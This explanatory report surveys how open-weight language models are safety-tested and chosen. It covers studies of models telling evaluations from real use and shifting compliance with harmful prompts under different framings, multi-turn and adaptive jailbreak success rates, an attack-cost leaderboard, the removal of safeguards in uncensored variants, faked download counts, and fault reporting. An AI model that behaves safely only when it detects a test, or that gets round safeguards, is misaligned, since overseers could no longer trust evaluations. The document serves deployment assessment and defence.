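Researchers tested whether 37 models could read a conversation and tell if it came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

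Much of this ability was recognition of the benchmark format. When the researchers used prompts whose layout no longer indicated whether they were tests, the best score fell to 0.622. The score of Gemma 2 9B, which had been labelling anything laid out like a benchmark as a test, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing.

To check whether such cues change how a model behaves, the researchers then gave 35 models 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench, each with several framings. With the original wording, the models complied 18.0% of the time on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. A hypothetical framing raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, by as much as 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Compliance with harmless prompts, used as a control, barely changed.

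Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in use. Their data are good evidence that framing changes safety scores, but poor evidence that these models behave more safely because they are being tested. Models complied less when the prompt called the situation real than when it mentioned a grader, and they complied most with the plain benchmark prompts. The researchers also altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing that activity towards "real use" made the model safer and pushing it towards "test" made it less safe, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that behaved well only for tests.

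There are other reasons for caution:

- Real users don't usually announce that their situation is real, so that framing is an imperfect stand-in for actual use.
- The result depends on the scorer. A judge model found 21 significant framing effects among 140 combinations of model and framing, while a keyword rule found one.
- One detailed comparison, of 2,587 pairs of real and hypothetical prompts, used a single model. Its outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing, but most of the change went to ambiguous answers and not to compliance.
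- Models far larger than 32 billion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, may be better at recognising tests.

Nayan and colleagues recommend testing each request twice, once in benchmark style and once as it might appear in real use. The clinic could do this by rewriting benchmark prompts as patient messages and sending them through its own software.

### Benchmarks that do not suit small models

Small models often give garbled or irrelevant answers, and many scorers have no good way to count them. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five well-known suites on 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Most of these suites give a harmful answer 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. Ambiguous answers were so common that they could decide a model's rank.

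AirBench is a set of 5,694 prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies. On it, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model not trained to follow instructions, outscored Llama 3.2 3B, a much later model that was. Judges rated 69% of GPT-2's answers ambiguous, 24% safe and 7% harmful. They rated 7% of Llama's answers ambiguous, 50% safe and 43% harmful. The next table shows both models' scores, calculated from these shares under four ways of treating ambiguous answers.

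| Treatment of ambiguous answers | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point, the usual rule | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Count as harmful | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Count as safe | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Leave out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 probably gives out less dangerous information than Llama because it can barely answer questions, but that is not a reason to deploy it. Shaik and colleagues found that ambiguous ratings were more common when answers were less fluent or less relevant to the prompt, so a safety score can partly reflect how well a model writes.

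The effect varies by benchmark. For 16 of the models, the researchers measured how far each one's rank moved depending on how ambiguous answers were treated. With GPT-4o as the judge, ranks moved an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench but less than one place on SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are short and simple. The study had no human labels for the ambiguous answers, so it can't show how many were harmful.

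The clinic's 24-billion-parameter model is well above this size range, and AirBench ratings were ambiguous much less often for models with at least 7 billion parameters. A deployer choosing a model to run on a phone should ask what share of answers were rated ambiguous before relying on any average.

### Longer conversations and adaptive attacks

Most safety benchmarks send a model one fixed prompt at a time and score each reply. A real user can keep talking, and an attacker can change approach after each answer. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models with both single prompts and conversations. The single-turn test used 1,024 separate prompts per model. In the multi-turn test, another model played the attacker in a conversation.

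| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
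| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

Every model did worse in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, by a factor of between 1.7 and 8.5. The ranking also changed: Phi-4 tied for the best single-turn result but came fourth in the multi-turn test, while Gemma went from fifth to first. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is about 0.62, so the single-turn ranking is a fair guide to the multi-turn ranking, but the multi-turn rates can't be estimated from the single-turn rates.

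Cisco sells products that defend against such attacks and used one of them to run the tests. It warns that its judge model may have produced false positives and negatives and that a rerun might give different figures. Chang and colleagues suggest that Google's attention to safety explains Gemma's small increase. But Gemma is also by far the smallest model in the table, and the study can't separate this explanation from the possibility that Gemma was less able to follow a long conversation and produce what the attacker wanted.

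Chang and colleagues cite a similar finding by Nasr and colleagues, who examined 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often succeeded almost 0% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Even in single-turn tests, a standard set of attacks can separate models that look similar on plain prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, then sent them again in forms altered with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points called the resilience gap. The average gap was about 21 points among the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the average gap among the five larger ones was roughly zero.

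Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or may refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, even harmless requests. The creators also found that their judge models tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The smaller group has only three models, so its large gap is tentative, but the clinic's model is in that size range and is worth testing under attack.

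### Ranking by the cost of an attack

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. Timm and colleagues prepared the first edition of the ranking in July 2026 and tested four leading closed models. They built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester built another 500. The goal was to get the models to help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks.

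The researchers tested in three stages because running every attack on every harmful request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a field and kept it if it succeeded on at least half. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same threshold. Finally, they ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that field. An attack had to succeed on at least 75% of these to count as a "universal jailbreak", so one lucky answer alone would not affect the ranking.

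The cost estimate starts from how much the researchers spent on searching and how many universal jailbreaks they found. It is then adjusted for near-duplicates, because an attacker needs only one working method, and ten versions of a method are not much easier to find than one. If the search finds nothing, the leaderboard gives a minimum cost. Even after 1,000 random attempts without a success, up to about 0.3% of such attacks might still work.

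| Model | Found by random search | Found by expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A cost is easier to act on than an attack success rate because a deployer can compare it with what an attacker might gain. The random search's success rates also had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the expert's across ten combinations of model and field, so an organisation without expert attackers could learn a good deal about a model's weak points from a cheap automated search.

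*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would actually cost. The success counts are probably too low. When people checked 600 of the answers, they found that the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

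The ranking includes no open-weight models, and its method would need changes to include them. Someone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the cheapest attack might not involve a jailbreak. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The clinic's filters still matter against attackers who can reach only its service, and the clinic could measure the cost of getting past them.

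### Leaderboards with hidden items

Some leaderboards keep part of their test secret to prevent contamination. Fortress has just over 1,000 harmful prompts, and Scale AI has published 500 of them. The Fortress ranking uses both the public and the private prompts. The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. If a model did much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, training on the practice set would be one likely reason.

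Hidden prompts make it much harder to train on the exact items or look them up, but a model can still recognise the style of a test, and a judge can still mislabel an answer. Hiding the prompts also doesn't add turns to a single-turn test, such as AILuminate's safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in normal use, but all the models tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

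MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most AILuminate grades compare a model with a reference built from the two safest open-weight models under 15 billion parameters. A model graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference. If 2% of the reference's answers are violating, a "Good" model's rate is between 1% and 3%. The same model could get a lower grade later if the reference improved.

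The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than one violating answer in a thousand and is the only grade with a fixed threshold. The clinic wants to claim the same rate for delayed emergency care, but the grade covers a different set of harms. MLCommons lists English, French, Chinese and Hindi versions as finished or in development, but no Spanish version.

Fortress's scoring can favor closed models whose companies use filters to block some prompts before the model sees them. Scale AI gives a blocked harmful prompt a risk score of zero, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A filter that blocked a tenth of all prompts at random would therefore improve a closed model's risk score without hurting its over-refusal score. An open-weight model doesn't get this advantage unless its deployer adds a filter.

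Outsiders have to trust the scoring of the private prompts, but open weights make those prompts easier to keep secret. A tester can run a downloaded model on its own computers, whereas prompts for a closed model normally pass through servers the developer controls, and the developer could keep a copy.

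## Downloads, likes and forum opinion

When several models have similar safety scores, a deployer may look at which ones other people use. The clinic could see a model's downloads over the past month and its total likes on Hugging Face. It could also consult rankings based on users' votes and read forum posts about the model. People download, like and praise models for many reasons, and safety is seldom the obvious one.

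### What counts as a download

*Models Download Stats* explains how Hugging Face counts downloads. For each model, the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small settings file called config.json, as a download. This includes requests for only information about the file. The count can therefore rise without anyone downloading the model's weights.

According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the site's download figures are not deduplicated by user, and only a model's publisher can buy the logs needed to estimate how many users downloaded it. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a stricter rule for datasets, which counts everything one internet address fetches within five minutes as one download.

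Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. If a company's test system contacts Hugging Face each time it loads a model, 200 times a day, it adds about 6,000 downloads a month, while a hospital that downloads the same model once and uses it for two years adds only one. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a publisher learns that Hugging Face doesn't count a download if users fetch the weights without requesting a file it tracks.

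Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, listed the most downloaded and most liked text-generation models on 30 September 2025. The table shows some of them.

| Model | Downloads in 30 days | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-2 | 11.6 million | 2,958 |
| Meta OPT-125M | 8.1 million | 218 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.6 million | 3,632 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 5.7 million | 541 |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 5.6 million | 633 |
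| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 3.6 million | 3,912 |
| Meta Llama 3 8B | 2.1 million | 6,332 |

The most downloaded model was GPT-2. Its answers are garbled, so few people are likely to have downloaded it to use them, and tutorials and automated software tests probably accounted for much of the total. OPT-125M, with 8.1 million downloads and 218 likes, looks like a similar case.

### Likes and a faked success

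A user has to log in and click a button to like a model. A like is therefore better evidence of approval than a download, but it doesn't show that the user has run the model. Sayed and Schuldt point out that people may like a model for its documentation, speed or novelty.

Downloads and likes can both be faked. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page whose owner copied the model card of an OpenAI release almost word for word, then told users to run a file that installed password-stealing software on Windows. The page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes, more likes than Qwen3-32B had in the table above.

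HiddenLayer, a security firm, concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated the numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. The danger was in the code that came with the model, but fake accounts could just as easily promote a model that itself contained a backdoor.

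### How preference votes work

On LMArena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. The site converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one will beat the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

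A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a famous company, but developers can still game the ranking. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, each with a random error of about 10 points in its rating, and publishes only the best result. The published rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Sayed and Schuldt repeat proposals from an earlier paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to limit the number of private versions and stop developers from withdrawing scores.

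A vote records which answer a person preferred when reading. If a clinic's AI assistant tells a patient with a swollen calf to wait until Monday, that answer may read well and win the vote, even though the swelling could be a blood clot that needs urgent care.

### What popularity tracks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest recent study of popularity on Hugging Face, *Learning From the Best*. They collected data on 2.67 million models on 28 February 2026. They then dropped models that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909.

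Downloads and likes had a rank correlation of only 0.36, so the researchers analysed them separately. For each measure, they compared the top 10% of models with the bottom 80% on 31 features. Popular models had longer model cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads, and 483 against 240 when ranked by likes. These cards also had more code examples and more links to code and research papers.

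Wu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict from these features whether a model was popular. Given a random popular model and a random unpopular one, it ranked the popular one higher 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. The length of the model card contributed most to both predictions. Other important features were model size, the number of files in the model's main folder and whether its publisher had compressed the weights.

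Compression mattered much more for likes than for downloads. Of the most liked models, 14.7% were compressed, compared with 31.1% of the least liked. The researchers suggest that people download a compressed copy to use but click like on the original. If so, the clinic should not give much weight to a compressed model's low like count.

None of the 31 features measures how safely a model behaves. The closest one records whether the publisher used SafeTensors, a file format that prevents weight files from running hidden code when someone loads them. The format protects the clinic's computer, but a model stored in it can still give dangerous advice.

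The study therefore can't test whether popular models are safer. The classifier's success also doesn't show that safety is irrelevant to popularity, because careful developers might produce both longer model cards and safer models. The researchers did not control for developers' reputations, which could also explain why well-documented models are popular.

### Popularity compared with test results

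No published study seems to compare the popularity of open-weight models with their safety scores. The closest, *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), compares popularity with accuracy. It tested the 500 most downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. Rank correlations between downloads and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 for the models as published, and from −0.15 to 0.21 after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data.

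Some popular models perform poorly on a test because they were built for something else. One model ranked 12th for downloads but 266th for performance on a set of tweets. Kadasi and colleagues suggest that such models may benefit from being well known, but this one was built for German and the tweets were in English. Its users may have chosen well for their own purposes. A deployer with a different purpose can't tell this from the download count.

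The table above also shows that models with similar download counts can differ widely in their resistance to attack. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 1B had almost the same number of downloads, but Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Qwen3-32B. Two models can't establish whether downloads correlate with safety, but a deployer who used downloads to judge the safety of these two would have missed this large difference.

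### Whether users reward permissive models

Popularity might even be a sign that a model is less safe. If users dislike refusals, they may favour models that refuse less, including models that comply with requests that a safe model would decline.

There is good evidence that people dislike refusals. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their contests, compared with 36% for other answers. The study did not adjust for differences between the prompts that drew refusals and those that didn't.

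Kireyev dealt with that problem by using the randomness in models' answers. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so he compared how often users sent another message in each case. He had enough data for 13 combinations of model and conversation collection. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect, though in one of them users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

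Two experiments suggest that users dislike refusals even when they are justified. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants judged whether a chatbot's reply was ethically appropriate. The way the model replied explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. Participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, though a short explanation made refusals more acceptable. A clinic that tuned its assistant for patient satisfaction could therefore get one that invents advice when it should send the patient to a nurse.

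These reactions could favour less safe models, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But the effect on a ranking may be small. If refusals cause the whole drop that Pasch found, a model that refuses 2% of prompts loses about 0.6 percentage points from its overall win rate, or roughly 4 rating points against an equal opponent. A model that refuses 10% loses about 20 rating points. Most models probably gain or lose more from the quality of their ordinary answers.

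### The reception of gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released on 5 August 2025, are a useful test because users complained about their refusals from the start. The next day, VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models* described opinion as split almost evenly. On SpeechMap, which measures how often models comply with politically sensitive or disallowed requests, the larger model complied less than 40% of the time, near the bottom among comparable open models.

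In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi collected complaints that the safeguards were annoying. One user could not get the model to recognise the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise". Most of the criticism that VentureBeat quoted was about the models' capabilities, not refusals. Users found the models good at maths and coding but poor at writing and short on general knowledge. Others, including Willison (2025) in *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, were enthusiastic.

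A forum consensus of this kind forms quickly and from little evidence. Users had tried the models for only hours, and a few well-known accounts supplied many of the quotable verdicts. One of the harshest came from a co-founder of Nous Research, a rival developer. According to thezvi, some users had also set the models up incorrectly, and Hugging Face's chief executive asked people to wait while hosting companies fixed early problems. Some of the complaints may have been about faulty setups. Money can also shape opinion, and paid influencers allegedly promoted Kimi K3.1 Pro.

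Informal tests can still catch what benchmarks miss. Techzine, which tried gpt-oss with questions adapted from the Reddit community LocalLLaMA, cites Meta's Llama 4 as a model whose weaknesses were clearer from a quick trial than from its benchmark scores. This example concerns usefulness, which people can judge in an afternoon. Such a trial would rarely reveal a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

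Despite the complaints about refusals, gpt-oss was popular. Eight weeks after release, the two models ranked third and fourth for likes in Sayed and Schuldt's list, and the smaller one ranked eighth for downloads. The smaller model was also among the most resistant in Cisco's tests. This is evidence against a simple rule that users prefer permissive models, though OpenAI's fame may have outweighed the annoyance, and a less restrictive version might have been even more popular. There is good evidence that refusals irritate users, but little evidence that this has made popular open-weight models less safe.

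### What wide use is worth

Popularity does have some practical benefits. Researchers are more likely to test a widely used model, so the clinic will find more published results for it. Its documentation is also likely to be better. Wu and colleagues found sections on intended use, limitations or risks in 12 of the 18 popular model cards they read, but they did not read the cards of unpopular models for comparison. Popularity also doesn't guarantee good documentation, since 96% of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues examined had cards with no information on bias, risks or limitations.

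A model with more users also has more people who may notice a fault. Supporters of open models often borrow a saying from open-source software, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024) examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, using data from October 2023. Likes correlated strongly (0.75) with the number of people who had contributed to a model's page or started a discussion there.

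The busiest model page had 246 people contributing or starting discussions, but no model had more than 18 people contributing changes to its files. One percent of models received 99% of downloads, and 71% received none. A clinic choosing between a well-known model and an obscure one with similar test results has good reason to prefer the well-known one, if only because someone is more likely to have found and fixed problems with the software that runs it.

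Users are best at noticing visible faults, such as a crash or a needless refusal. A patient who gets a plausible but wrong answer may never realise that it is wrong. The people discussing the original model also will not have tried the clinic's fine-tuned and compressed copy.

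## Altered copies, fault reports and what silence means

People often modify open-weight models and publish the results. Someone searching Hugging Face for a well-known model may find dozens of uncensored variants beside the original and wonder whether they should count against the original in a safety assessment.

### Counting uncensored variants

The latest large count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 were:

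- 3,471 original uncensored models;
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models;
- 547 merges, which blend uncensored models with others;
- 178 harmful datasets.

These figures count pages on the site, so two pages with identical weights count twice.

Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, which run on ordinary computers. The originals came from many more accounts, 61% of which published only one. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original from Hugging Face does little to reduce the supply, because copies remain under other accounts. One of the three largest redistributors has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but anyone who downloaded any of its 936 copies can still use and share them.

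The researchers also searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. They classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, or designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They classed the rest, including general chatbots and tools for processing documents, as ambiguous. No person checked a sample of the classifications, so the true share could be higher or lower.

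*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a much lower share. Two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand, found 229 applications built on uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers labelled "not safe for work", and one was a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The two research teams defined "malicious" differently, so the figures can't show whether malicious use has grown.

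Counts of uncensored models also depend on how researchers identify them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) relied on keywords in names, tags and model cards, including "roleplay", which could also match models with their refusals intact. Lin and colleagues mapped which models and datasets each model came from, then trained a classifier on 2,436 labelled models. If someone had fine-tuned an uncensored model on harmful data, the classifier could identify the result as uncensored even when its page didn't mention it.

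| Study | Data up to | Method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links to labelled models and datasets | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, then a judge model | 12,360 |

Lin and colleagues' method was right 98.9% of the time in a test on labelled models, compared with 74.2% for keyword matching. But they also used a broader definition, which included models that had never had safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is an ordinary early release from the French company Mistral that nobody had stripped of safeguards.

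The similar totals from Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs are therefore partly a coincidence. Compressed copies make up about three quarters of the first total and two thirds of the second, so the number of distinct altered models is probably a few thousand. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a more recent figure of more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored on the site in July 2026. That count leaves out any model whose publisher didn't use the tags.

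Uncensored variants are a small part of what Hugging Face hosts. The 8,608 pages Sokhansanj found were about 0.4% of the site's two million models. Together they had 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular Qwen model.

### What altered copies say about the original

Uncensored variants are strong evidence that people can remove trained-in safeguards. Sokhansanj sent 50 harmful requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300, its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time. Verdicts from Llama 3.3 70B, another candidate judge, matched only 68.3% of the time.

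Lin and colleagues found that models altered by one method complied with 78% of harmful requests, compared with 21% for the original models. For a second method, the figures were 68% and 13%. Compression made little difference, so a compressed copy of an uncensored model is usually uncensored too.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this harder. Developers should take this seriously when deciding whether to publish weights, and testers can examine how a model behaves with its safeguards removed. The clinic's patients can't alter the assistant this way because they have no access to its weights. The clinic mainly needs to make sure it hasn't downloaded an altered copy by mistake.

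The number of uncensored variants of a model is poor evidence that it is less safe than its rivals, because the number can also reflect how popular the model is and how easy variants are to make. 10a Labs found that Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the rise, and 10a Labs thinks people chose them because they were widely used. After a tool that automated the uncensoring process appeared in late 2025, the number of new uncensored originals rose from about 89 a month to 338.

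Dividing the number of uncensored copies by a measure of popularity, such as the total number of altered copies, would help. Suppose one model has 50,000 altered copies, of which 500 are uncensored, and another has 2,000, of which 40 are uncensored. The first has far more uncensored copies but half the rate. Even the rate could mislead, because people have little reason to uncensor a model that rarely refuses anything.

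Sokhansanj noticed that Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% of uncensored variants, and suggested that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. The study didn't test this, and a loss of interest in Phi would also produce the same trend. A fair comparison would require putting the same effort into removing each model's safeguards.

### Checking where a copy came from

A model's page often doesn't identify the model it was built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face have this parent model listed in the field meant for it. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36% of model producers and 22% of users cited missing links between models and their parents as an obstacle to tracing models.

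A familiar name doesn't guarantee that a model is the original either. Software usually finds a model on Hugging Face by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and put a different model at the old address. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this attack. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that it gave researchers access to infrastructure behind Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms.

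The clinic could check its model as follows:

1. Follow a link from the developer's own website to its Hugging Face account, instead of searching for the model by name.
2. Record the commit, an identifier for one exact version of the files, and download that version. OODA Loop cites expert advice to do this and to keep the files in a trusted location.
3. Calculate a hash of each weight file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the developer's.
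4. Send the model about 20 plainly harmful requests before fine-tuning it, since fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals.
5. Compress and fine-tune this copy, and keep a record of each change.

The hash check works only for an exact copy. If the clinic downloaded a compressed version from another account, its hash would differ from the original's even if whoever compressed it had done nothing wrong. The clinic can avoid this problem by compressing the original model in-house. Some large redistributors publish ordinary and uncensored copies side by side. One that 10a Labs studied had more than 26,000 models, few of them uncensored.

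The harmful requests in step 4 check whether the copy has been altered and don't measure the model's safety. At the average rates that Sokhansanj measured, an uncensored variant would comply with about 16 of the 20 requests and an unaltered model with about 4. Individual models vary, so a result in between would require running the same requests on a copy from the developer's account. The requests would probably not reveal a backdoor.

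Researchers can also trace a model's ancestry from its weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that perfectly separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from unrelated models in their main tests. It also correctly identified which three of ten public models were related to Llama 2. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical method to produce a short list of likely parents at a chosen level of confidence.

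These methods could expose a company that sells someone else's model as its own. They are less useful for spotting an uncensored variant, because it is derived from the original and would pass the test.

A model file can also carry ordinary malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them, and at least two were advertised as uncensored. Five is very few, but a scan can find only the kinds of attack it looks for.

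Many developers don't seem to check where a model came from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched GitHub for 16,977 models that a public database had flagged as security risks, and found projects that referred to 22.1% of them. None of the common patterns it identified in the code that used these models included a check of the model's origin. Developers may have checked by hand, which the code wouldn't show, and a flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious. Still, a deployer shouldn't assume that earlier users have verified a popular copy.

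### How fault reports travel

Suppose a nurse at the clinic finds that the assistant told a Spanish-speaking patient with a swollen calf to wait until Monday. The clinic first needs to confirm the fault by sending the same message several times to the same configuration, since answers vary between runs. It should then try the message on the original model, without the compression, fine-tuning or added instructions. If the original gives the same advice, other deployers may have the same problem. If not, one of the clinic's changes probably caused it, and the clinic can add them back one at a time to find out which.

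If the fault is in the original, the clinic has to decide whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 AI fault-reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know these systems existed or which one to use. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

Developers said they needed to know the exact version and how the person reporting the fault had accessed the model, but most forms asked only for the model's name. For an open-weight model, a useful report would also include the commit, the numerical precision, the system prompt and any fine-tuning. Without these details, the developer may be unable to reproduce a real fault and may dismiss it.

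An organisation that receives a fault report often doesn't share it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the same fault could affect several companies' models. Someone who finds such a fault has to fill in a separate form for each company.

This is the main argument for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected organisations privately and gives them time to respond before the details become public. Security researchers have long handled software faults this way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that pass each report to everyone subscribed to its subject, so that Meta, for example, would receive all reports about Llama 3.3.

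Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system like this. It has six required questions and can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases. They consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions on faults they had already found. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed faults would attract attackers, and that small developers may struggle to connect to the system.

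Coordinated disclosure is harder with open weights, because the developer can't fix other people's copies. Thousands of unknown deployers may each need to act, and a public announcement may be the only way to reach them. Attackers who read the announcement also learn what to try. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of faults spreading through fine-tuned copies to future work.

So the clinic would benefit from subscribing to the developer's updates and regularly checking the model's discussion page. If it records which original model its assistant is based on, it can tell whether a warning applies.

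Hugging Face can act quickly on a report. It removed one malicious model within two days, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). But only 16.5% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified carried the site's label for content unsuitable for all audiences, so the absence of a warning on a model's page is weak evidence that the model is unaltered.

### What silence is worth

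A deployer may find no reports of a particular fault and conclude that the model doesn't have it. How much that silence is worth depends on how often people use the model and how often they report what goes wrong:

expected reports = uses × fault rate × reporting rate

Suppose people use a model a million times, it gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 uses, and users report one in every 1,000 dangerous answers. There will be ten dangerous answers and an expected 0.01 reports. If reports are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 99%. The next table shows the results for different fault rates, with the same number of uses and the same reporting rate.

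| Fault rate | Dangerous answers | Expected reports | Chance of no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
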